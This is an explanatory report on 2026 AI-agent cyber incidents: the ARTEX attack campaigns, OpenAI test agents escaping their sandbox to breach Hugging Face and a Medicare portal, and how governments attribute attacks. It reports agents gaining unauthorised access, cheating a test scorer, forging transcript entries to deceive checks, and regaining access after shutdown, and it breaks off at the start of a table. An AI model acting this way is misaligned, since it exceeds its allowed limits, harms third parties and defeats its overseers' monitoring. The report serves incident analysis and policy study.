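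In the first campaign that investigators described in detail, a hacker stole customer data from South Korean financial companies between late September and early October. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address, which hosted a copy of ARTEX and an open folder with the hacker's instructions in Chinese. The hacker also asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups that might buy the data. In one session he appeared to give his own nickname and home city in Guangdong province, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that he was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. South Korea's financial regulator warned the banks' customers about scams.

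Microsoft described the second campaign on 21 October. It blamed Storm-0940, a group it had tracked since 2021 and considered aligned with the Chinese state, for an attack on the American company ConnectWise. ConnectWise sold a backup service that had standing permission to enter its customers' Microsoft accounts, so anyone with the service's credentials could try to enter all of them. The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that they then explored some of these systems and changed credentials so that they could return.

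The group was identified through its internet addresses. The ConnectWise intruders used an address from an operation days earlier, in which Storm-0940's servers had made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations. Another security company, Huntress, had noticed the ConnectWise activity before Microsoft explained it and confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 customer accounts, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) shows that ConnectWise accepted Microsoft's conclusion partly on the basis of intelligence from Microsoft. ConnectWise's statement therefore only weakly supports the attribution.

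CrowdStrike reported the third campaign on 29 October, saying that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used one copy of ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days that month. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike told the trade publication CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140 of them, but that total includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. It had confirmed that the hackers were active after the break-in at nine organisations.

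The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show how people and agents divided the work. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that they contain instructions in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". These told the agents, for example, to extract administrators' passwords or to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's security software. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

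Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that an operator attacking a Greek government body gave the agents a 2022 file from the body's mail server and a key that he said came from a 2024 leak. The agents used both to get in. The old material suggests that the operator had access to the results of earlier espionage, although hackers also trade such files. The attackers also installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. CrowdStrike had followed Vapor Panda's servers, programs and targets since 2021, so it had years of material for comparison.

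CrowdStrike considered the three campaigns separate. There were others as well:

- Investigators in Japan found ARTEX on six foreign servers that someone had used against about 80 businesses.
- Google saw criminal extortion gangs using it from late August.
- Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents stealing access keys for AI models and using them to pay for further theft, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Amazon suspected several unconnected groups with links to China.

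### What the FBI and CISA have said

In its alert of 13 November the FBI attributed the ARTEX attacks to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and named no government. It said the tool let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI said they chose these models because they were capable, fairly cheap and had no visible safeguards against requests that mentioned penetration testing.

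News reports disagree on what the FBI wrote about ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) refers to "access" to more than 2,250 customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) refers to attempted sign-ins. The second version is better because Microsoft had said that most attempts failed, and the FBI referred to "attempted authentication" in a statement on 17 November, as News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reported.

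CISA went further on 30 November, disclosing that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It listed ARTEX, Cairn and three other tools. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, it did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were involved. CISA's view was that the tools had changed the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but not the methods hackers use or the flaws they exploit.

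Most of CISA's advice was therefore familiar. The agency told organisations to install security updates, expose fewer systems to the internet and limit what each account can do. Some of its advice would also help investigators, such as keeping logs on a separate system that intruders cannot alter and practising how to collect evidence quickly. CISA also wanted organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect a system.

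Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). But hasty repairs can destroy evidence. The FBI asked victims to save their logs before cancelling stolen credentials, as long as this did not delay urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026).

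### The suspected breaches at US agencies

On 4 December The New York Times reported that unnamed US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into government systems. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* lists three sets of systems: an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Department of Agriculture.

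The officials had grown more confident of a link to China in the days before the report, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*. The article also describes disruption to the Agriculture Department's systems for farm loans and financial assistance, and says the disruption got worse when staff had to change passwords. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything especially sensitive.

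None of this is a public attribution. The FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX with these breaches or blame China for them. CISA and the CIA declined to comment on the report, and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond. CISA's disclosure about federal agencies is consistent with the officials' account but does not confirm which agencies or hackers were involved. Microsoft's finding about Storm-0940 does not establish who carried out the breaches either, since it could have been another group.

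China rejected the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, complained of "politically motivated disinformation" and said cybersecurity was being used to smear China. China responds in much the same way to most such accusations, so its denial is little help in judging whether this one is true.

President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He seemed to assume that China was responsible, but he presented no finding and announced no response.

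Criminals in several countries could have used ARTEX, so the officials presumably have evidence beyond its presence, but they have not made that evidence public. Hindustan Times, summarising the Times report, adds that it was unclear whether China was doing anything beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier years. Officials and experts were struck that several intrusions had succeeded in different places at once. This could point to one campaign, but one would also expect it if many unrelated hackers had acquired a faster tool in the same few months.

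In what may be a similar case, Hindustan Times also reported that Canada had detected a suspected AI-assisted cyberattack and warned that public websites might go offline. It is unclear who was responsible or what the AI did. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a chatbot that helped write a script to a team of agents. A government may also take its own websites down as a precaution, as Britain and Finland did during the PHP repairs, so the warning is not proof of serious damage.

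### Which attack was the first autonomous one?

Companies have described at least four attacks as the first of their kind: GTG-1002, the Taiwan intrusion, Google's case and JadePuffer. JadePuffer was an extortion operation that the security company Sysdig analysed in mid-2026. Ankura's *Malware Activity* reports that an AI agent broke into an exposed server, copied its database, collected passwords and keys, and searched the internal network.

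| Attack | Claim | What people did | What agents decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | First documented large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention" (Anthropic) | Chose the targets and made the main decisions | Most technical steps |
| JadePuffer | Apparently the first ransomware operation that an agent conducted from end to end (Sysdig) | Presumably launched the agent | The steps from break-in to extortion |
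| Taiwan | First observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government (Dream) | Chose the targets, built the system and disguised the task as a test | The route and new tactics after failures |
| exploit_agent | First fully autonomous AI-powered attack (Google) | Built and started the system, and probably chose the kind of target | Which flaw to exploit and how |

The claims conflict less than the headlines suggest, because most cover only one type of attack, whether large-scale, ransomware or against a government. Google's claim is the broadest. It is also the strongest on the planning of an attack, because the system involved found and exploited new flaws without waiting for a person to select one.

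In all four attacks, though, people decided to break in and set up agents to do it. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face in July were more autonomous by that measure. Calling an attack the first also depends on what researchers have noticed. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd said the Taiwan intrusion was merely the first AI-driven attack on a government "we've heard about". Dream learned of it only because somebody had left an archive online, and more careful operators may have avoided discovery.

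### Why a clue to the operator does not prove a state's order

In November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, waited two weeks and then installed a program through which an AI agent could send commands. Kaspersky found comments in Chinese, the use of a Chinese internet service, and restarts of the control server, mostly during business hours. It concluded that the operator spoke Chinese but did not link the campaign to any known group.

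The clues could not support a firmer conclusion. More than a billion people speak Chinese, and most of them do not work for the Chinese government. Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and criminals also work office hours. Anyone can download the tools. Attackers can also plant all three kinds of clue to mislead investigators.

AI agents weaken some of these clues further because they can work in any language and at any hour. The use of a Chinese model is weak evidence of a Chinese attacker if attackers everywhere choose DeepSeek because it is cheap and compliant. The instructions that a person typed are better evidence than anything the agent wrote, so the transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign are valuable. However, they mostly show what the operator wanted and seldom show why.

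The South Korean bank thefts and the Vapor Panda campaign show that language, tools and timing can be weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Both operators wrote in Chinese, and both ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek in the same autumn. CrowdStrike nevertheless judged the bank thief to be an individual and Vapor Panda to be an espionage group with links to China. The judgments differed because of the targets, the attempt to sell the data and Vapor Panda's long record of earlier intrusions.

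Strong evidence linking an attack to an espionage group does not show how close the group is to the government, and companies use different terms for that relationship. Anthropic called GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "state-aligned", and CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda as "China-nexus", which means only that the group has some connection to China. News reports often replace all three terms with "Chinese state hackers".

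A group can serve a state without acting on its orders. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, alleging that the company had carried out some intrusions at the request of Chinese ministries and others on its own initiative, and had then tried to sell the stolen data to government offices. The traces on a victim's server could look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the contract, payment records or messages between the company and its client, and would also have to decide how much state control the law requires. Intelligence agencies sometimes obtain such records but seldom publish them.

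## Attacks by AI developers' own agents that nobody ordered

In the ARTEX campaigns, investigators looked for the person behind the agents and sometimes found that person's typed instructions. Hugging Face also looked for such a person after agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but nobody had ordered the attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had set them a test and did not know for nine days that they had broken into another company to pass the test.

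### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an "autonomous AI agent system" had entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring had flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days.

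Hugging Face had correctly recognised the intruder as a set of AI agents, but it could not tell who was running them. It thought the agents used a framework built for security research, and it suggested the model could be either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any. Both explanations involved a hostile operator. The company reported the intrusion to the police.

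Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, with some safeguards switched off for the test. Nobody outside OpenAI was likely to have samples of the model's behaviour, so investigators probably could not have identified it by comparing the agents' commands or writing with those of known models.

One clue did point to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's later technical report, when the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The name alone didn't establish that OpenAI was the source, because hackers often route attacks through machines they have broken into, and OpenAI could have been another victim. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the name or what it concluded from it.

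### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents shared a store of software packages, run on a program called Artifactory, and found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Press reports differ on when the incident began. The Decoder, for example, gives 9 July. OpenAI's technical report has the most precise dates, in Coordinated Universal Time:

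| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team sees some of this activity around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they decide the test need not stop |
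| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover the break-in and take the store offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from a Hugging Face server and, about 11 hours later, run their own commands on one |
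| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff already knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On 5 July responders treated the problem as a security flaw and repaired it, but the agents still tended to look for ways around their limits. They were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*,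 the company later described the incident as a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue what their makers intended) as much as of security.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew it was talking to the other party in the same incident.

Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence of a link than a similar method of attack would have been, because a credential is a secret string that belongs to a single account. Both companies had also come across the same outside account.

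OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in its announcement on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Liability is a separate question from intent, and this report discusses the law on it later.

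### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. The researchers had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

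About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret strings that served as proof of success. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. So they started looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how it worked.

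OpenAI had not installed any such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the strings they had calculated, without attacking anyone.

Hugging Face gave a slightly different motive. In a later technical account covering about 17,600 recovered actions, it inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). By then Hugging Face knew about OpenAI's test. Its first disclosure, which relied on its own evidence, had not suggested a motive.

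The transcripts are better evidence. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting at the scorer or learning about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check it carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. But in both accounts, the agents wanted to pass a test by cheating.

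In the transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and the researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A few agents showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

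### In what sense the attack was coordinated

The agents coordinated by sharing stolen credentials, handing out tasks and using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. Some also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

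Nobody had planned the attack. On 9 July one agent asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and the next day another found some. After a third agent reproduced a way of extracting data from Hugging Face's servers and posted it on 11 July, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful.

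No single agent was in command. The agent that organised much of the work on deceiving the scorer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but it was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Coordination also failed at times. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI assistants may have made the agents look better organised than they were. The agents were also mostly copies of one model, so they could understand one another's cryptic messages and reach similar conclusions without much discussion.

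Whether this was a campaign depends on who counts as the actor. The agents' purpose was broadly the same throughout, but OpenAI, which ran them all, did not share it. The agents used common tools, credentials and storage, so it makes sense to treat them as one actor when linking incidents. A government that did so would still have to explain publicly that no person or organisation had directed the campaign, because "coordinated attack" would otherwise suggest that someone had ordered it.

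### Altered records

The agents also tampered with the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The researchers found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all. Every example was a small, obvious test. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators, but they also often reasoned about how to get past security checks.

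The researchers found no sign that any agent had erased an earlier part of its transcript, but they could not rule it out, since successful tampering might leave no trace. The board may also be an imperfect record, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had regained administrator access to the system that held it.

The researchers could not check everything else that OpenAI reported. Their agreed period began on 26 June, although Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The missed warnings, the extent of the damage and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside their remit. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. The researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

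OpenAI's account of those matters therefore rests mainly on its own investigation. OpenAI says in a summary that it worked with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its findings. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to have enough access in future cases to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to test how the model's behaviour changes when parts of that data are left out.

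### Whether the agents were hostile or out of control

The agents did real harm by copying four private code repositories and taking private data and working credentials. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. This fits the transcripts, in which the agents treated Hugging Face as a source of information for their test. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the case does not rule that out.

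OpenAI was able to stop the agents, and could have done so earlier if it had understood what was happening. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and the attack had largely died down before Hugging Face cut off the rest. On 19 and 20 July OpenAI halted the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package store that they had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported that all work on that family of research models had been shut down, although it found one more version running on 29 July.

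Stopping the agents did not end the intrusion. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. An operator that shuts its agents down must also find the passwords, accounts and programs they left behind, including those on other companies' machines.

### The Medicare portal

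On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The case then became public, and a parliamentary hearing discussed it on 6 October.

OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it made the discovery. An operator may need time to find out which system its agents entered and what they did there, but in July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the company's credentials, before it understood the whole incident. A victim that hears nothing for 12 weeks may lose evidence, because many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months.

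In the last weekend of September, a team at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours trying to find out from public data what OpenAI's agents had been doing to Australian government systems and other websites. Their paper, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), covers activity from March to September.

The investigators could do this because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. The agents' own tools could fetch pages but could not do everything a browser can, so the agents used public web services to open pages. One of these services publishes a report on each page it opens. The investigators read those reports, along with copies of requests in web archives and messages that agents had posted on a wiki.

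The agents seem to have started with harmless research tasks, such as finding prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When they could not get the data in the ordinary way, they entered a test version of the institute's website, used by its staff, and took data from it. As far as the investigators know, all of that data was already public.

The traces do not show how far the agents got elsewhere. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data. The team had also started from reports that the agents were OpenAI's, and a request in a web archive may not show who made it.

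Some of the public traces date from around the time of the Medicare access. They include an attempt against a US Department of Education database on 17 June, probes of a climate-data website on 19 June and a request for Australian prescription data on 21 June. The timing makes it plausible that the Medicare access came from the same kind of research task, but does not establish it. The Hugging Face attackers also used a web-testing service together with a service that opened pages for them. That resemblance is slightly better evidence, though similar models might come up with the same method independently.

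### Other incidents, and how long notice took

AI agents also probed government sites in the United States and Canada. Besides the Education Department, Majid and colleagues list the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a private hospital group. At the Education Department, an agent sent a request that could have made a badly protected database return more records than it should. The investigators found the attempt but did not verify that it had worked. A probe like this is closer to checking for a weakness than to breaking in, but a government that saw many at once could reasonably suspect preparations for an attack.

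Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents, and these disclosures are among the roughly 30 accounts the Mitiga executive counted. So the behaviour is not limited to one company's models or test equipment. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards.

The next table gives the delays in four incidents involving OpenAI's agents, counted from the first known access.

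| Incident | Access | Detection | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By OpenAI in August, after 44 to 74 days | To Australia after 84 days |
| OpenAI's package store | 26 June | By OpenAI after 9 days, although a first alert came after one day | To JFrog, which makes Artifactory, after 10 days |
| System that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company | 9 July | By Hugging Face within 4 days | From Hugging Face to Modal after 4 days |
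| Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face within 2 days and by OpenAI after 9 | From OpenAI to Hugging Face after 9 days |

Hugging Face recognised the intrusion a week before OpenAI did and warned Modal about the agents before OpenAI knew they had left its network. Four incidents from one company are too few to show what is typical, especially since companies can only report the cases they find. But these four do show that a government should not count on the operator to be the first to know.

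### What the US agencies mean by a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA used the term "control incident" for a significant action that an AI system takes without instructions and that breaches its operator's limits. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) counts breaches of implied limits as well as stated ones, even if they affect nobody outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident when its agents reached the internet on 8 July, three days before they entered Hugging Face's servers. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. An agent's failed attempt to break out of its confinement on 8 May would probably count as a near-miss.

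A control incident is caused by an AI, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a system or information. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI because its agents had exceeded their limits. For Hugging Face, it was a cybersecurity incident, as it would have been if a person had carried it out.

The agencies do not count an attack as a control incident if the agent was obeying an adversary's hidden commands, because they consider that agent instructed. Suppose two companies each ask an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and both agents break into a supplier's server. The first does so because a web page contained a hidden command to steal the supplier's passwords. The second does so because it found the public price list out of date and decided to look for a newer one. Only the second break-in is a control incident, because the first is an ordinary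 attack that used the agent as a tool. The agencies also consider an agent instructed if it acts on a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in its model.

The distinction helps a government decide what to do. In the first case, it would look for whoever wrote the hidden command, while the company made its agent harder to mislead. In the second, there is no adversary to find, and the remedy is to change how the developer trains the agent and what the operator lets it access.

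The July message board makes this scheme harder to apply. Many agents joined the attack after other agents urged them to or assigned them tasks, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken these messages for instructions. Neither OpenAI nor, as far as anyone knows, an outside adversary sent the messages, so the break-in still seems to be a control incident. But the board did not verify who was posting. If a hostile outsider had found a way to post there, a few messages might have redirected hundreds of agents, and investigators would have had to trace each message to its author to discover the outsider's role. Wijk and colleagues could trace virtually any message, but only because they had the transcripts.

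### Practices on evidence and notice, and what they offer victims

The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices on evidence include watching for unexpected activity, ensuring that monitoring works and cannot easily be disabled, and collecting, keeping and analysing incident records. The document also recommends verifying and strengthening the agents' confinement before letting them resume. OpenAI rebuilt its package store before restarting the tests on 7 July, but the new defences failed within a day.

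The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of this is a legal duty. The statutory duties to report incidents are separate and covered later. The agencies also ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, agree on how to score an incident's severity and run drills.

Some of the technical advice is closely relevant to the July case. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and building defences on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit flaws. If OpenAI had followed the first recommendation, agents in separate tests would have found it much harder to pool their discoveries.

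The Mitiga executive says the document gives victims very little help. It is addressed to developers and, in some cases, organisations that deploy such agents. It mentions victims mainly as people the developer should contact or accept reports from. A reporting channel is useful only to a victim that knows whose agents were responsible, and on 16 July Hugging Face did not know that it should call OpenAI.

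A victim can use the ordinary guidance on cybersecurity incidents, since a break-in calls for much the same repairs whoever was behind it, but that guidance does not help it find out whether the intruder came from a developer's test. Hugging Face publishes its findings, employs AI specialists and was able to run a large model on its own machines to analyse the attack. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. A small hospital or town council would have much less chance of reconstructing what happened, and might learn that an AI company was responsible only if the company told it.

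## How governments have blamed states for large cyber incidents, and what they did next

OpenAI eventually told Hugging Face that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, but governments that order attacks on other countries almost never admit it. The victim's government therefore has to work out whom to blame and whether to do so publicly. Governments have made such accusations since at least 2007. They have become better at identifying the attacker, but there is little evidence that blame alone prevents further attacks.

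### From evidence to accusation

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023) treats official accusations against other states as a distinct kind of attribution. One example is Britain's statement on NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and made computers around the world unusable. In February 2018 the British government announced that its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible, according to The Washington Times (2018). The government also judged that the Kremlin was responsible, citing "the high confidence assessment and the broader context".

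After the NCSC's analysts had judged who ran the operation, ministers decided who should be held responsible for it. The "broader context" was presumably Russia's conduct towards Ukraine, which nobody could have established by examining infected computers.

Analysts begin with technical findings, such as shared code, servers and working habits. Intelligence services may add intercepted messages, an informant's account or material from the attacker's own machines. This secret evidence can link a suspected group to a specific government agency, but governments are reluctant to publish it. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack that had destroyed data at the film studio Sony Pictures. It cited similarities in code, servers and tools, but many security researchers found this evidence unconvincing. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks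 for years, which would explain why officials were more certain than their published evidence seemed to justify.

The analysts then state how confident they are, which CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* treats as one of the basic tasks of attribution. In British usage, "almost certain" means a probability of about 95% or more, while American analysts use "high confidence" mainly to describe the quality and range of their evidence. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

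Governments usually consult allies before publicly blaming a state. Australia blamed Russia for NotPetya a day after Britain did, based on advice from its own agencies and consultations with the US and British governments, according to Taylor (2018) in *Australian Government attribution of the 'NotPetya' cyber incident to Russia*. A joint accusation is harder to dismiss as one country's grudge. But the evidence can look stronger than it is when many governments sign, because several of them may be relying on the same intelligence report.

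Whether to blame a state publicly is a political choice. President Obama's directive on cyber incidents, which still underlies the US system, did not cover sanctions, indictments or public blame, according to a Washington Post passage quoted by CircleID (2016). *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) describes the decision as complex, with trade-offs among many considerations.

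A government can also stop short of a full accusation. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* treats attribution as a spectrum from official silence to naming a state-linked attacker. On 18 November 2026, for example, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin told Congress in writing that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had been attacking US infrastructure since early in the year. Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the sectors he mentioned, including transport, health care and water, but no particular victims. Such a general accusation is hard to disprove and does not oblige the government to respond to any one attack.

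### How severity decides who takes charge

A government has to decide which officials will run the response long before it is ready to blame anyone. The United States and Britain choose them by rating the harm.

The US scale runs from 0, for an unsubstantiated or trivial event, to 5, for an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the government or people's lives. A level 2 incident may affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence, and a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on them. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant", and the government may set up a group to coordinate the agencies. The FBI then leads the investigation, CISA leads technical help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. CISA's draft update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025)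 includes attributing an attack and linking it to related incidents in the FBI's part of the work.

The scale dates from 2016 and is probably still in force. The draft update keeps the scale, and public comment on the draft closed in February 2025, according to CISA's page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA had earlier said that the 2016 plan would remain in effect until it released the new one, and there is no sign that it has released it. The draft is already out of date in relying on the Cyber Safety Review Board to learn lessons from major incidents. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies.

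Britain has sorted cyber incidents into six categories since 2018, with Category 1 the most severe. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023) defines a Category 1 emergency as one that causes sustained disruption of essential services or harms national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers lead the response through COBR, the government's emergency committee. The NCSC leads in Categories 2 and 3, either the NCSC or the police lead in Category 4, and the police lead in Categories 5 and 6.

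These categories are still in use. The Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*, guidance for councils that was online in July 2026, uses them to explain who will contact a council after an attack. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC had counted 18 "highly significant" (Category 2) incidents in a single year. The threshold for Category 1 is high enough that the 2017 WannaCry attack, which shut down several hospitals for prolonged periods, was rated only Category 2, according to the security firm IRM (2018).

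Because both scales are based on harm, a government can use them before it knows who or what caused an incident. They still reflect an assumption that someone meant to cause it. The US scale has a column for the attacker's intended consequence, and the British definitions all refer to a "cyber attack". If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers while looking for research data, officials could rate the damage but would have nothing sensible to put in the US scale's intent column.

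### Eight accusations

| Incident | Date of harm | Date of public blame | Who blamed whom | Evidence published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | From 27 April 2007 | 1 May 2007 | Estonia's foreign minister blamed Russian state bodies | Internet addresses | Blocked foreign traffic; brought in allied experts |
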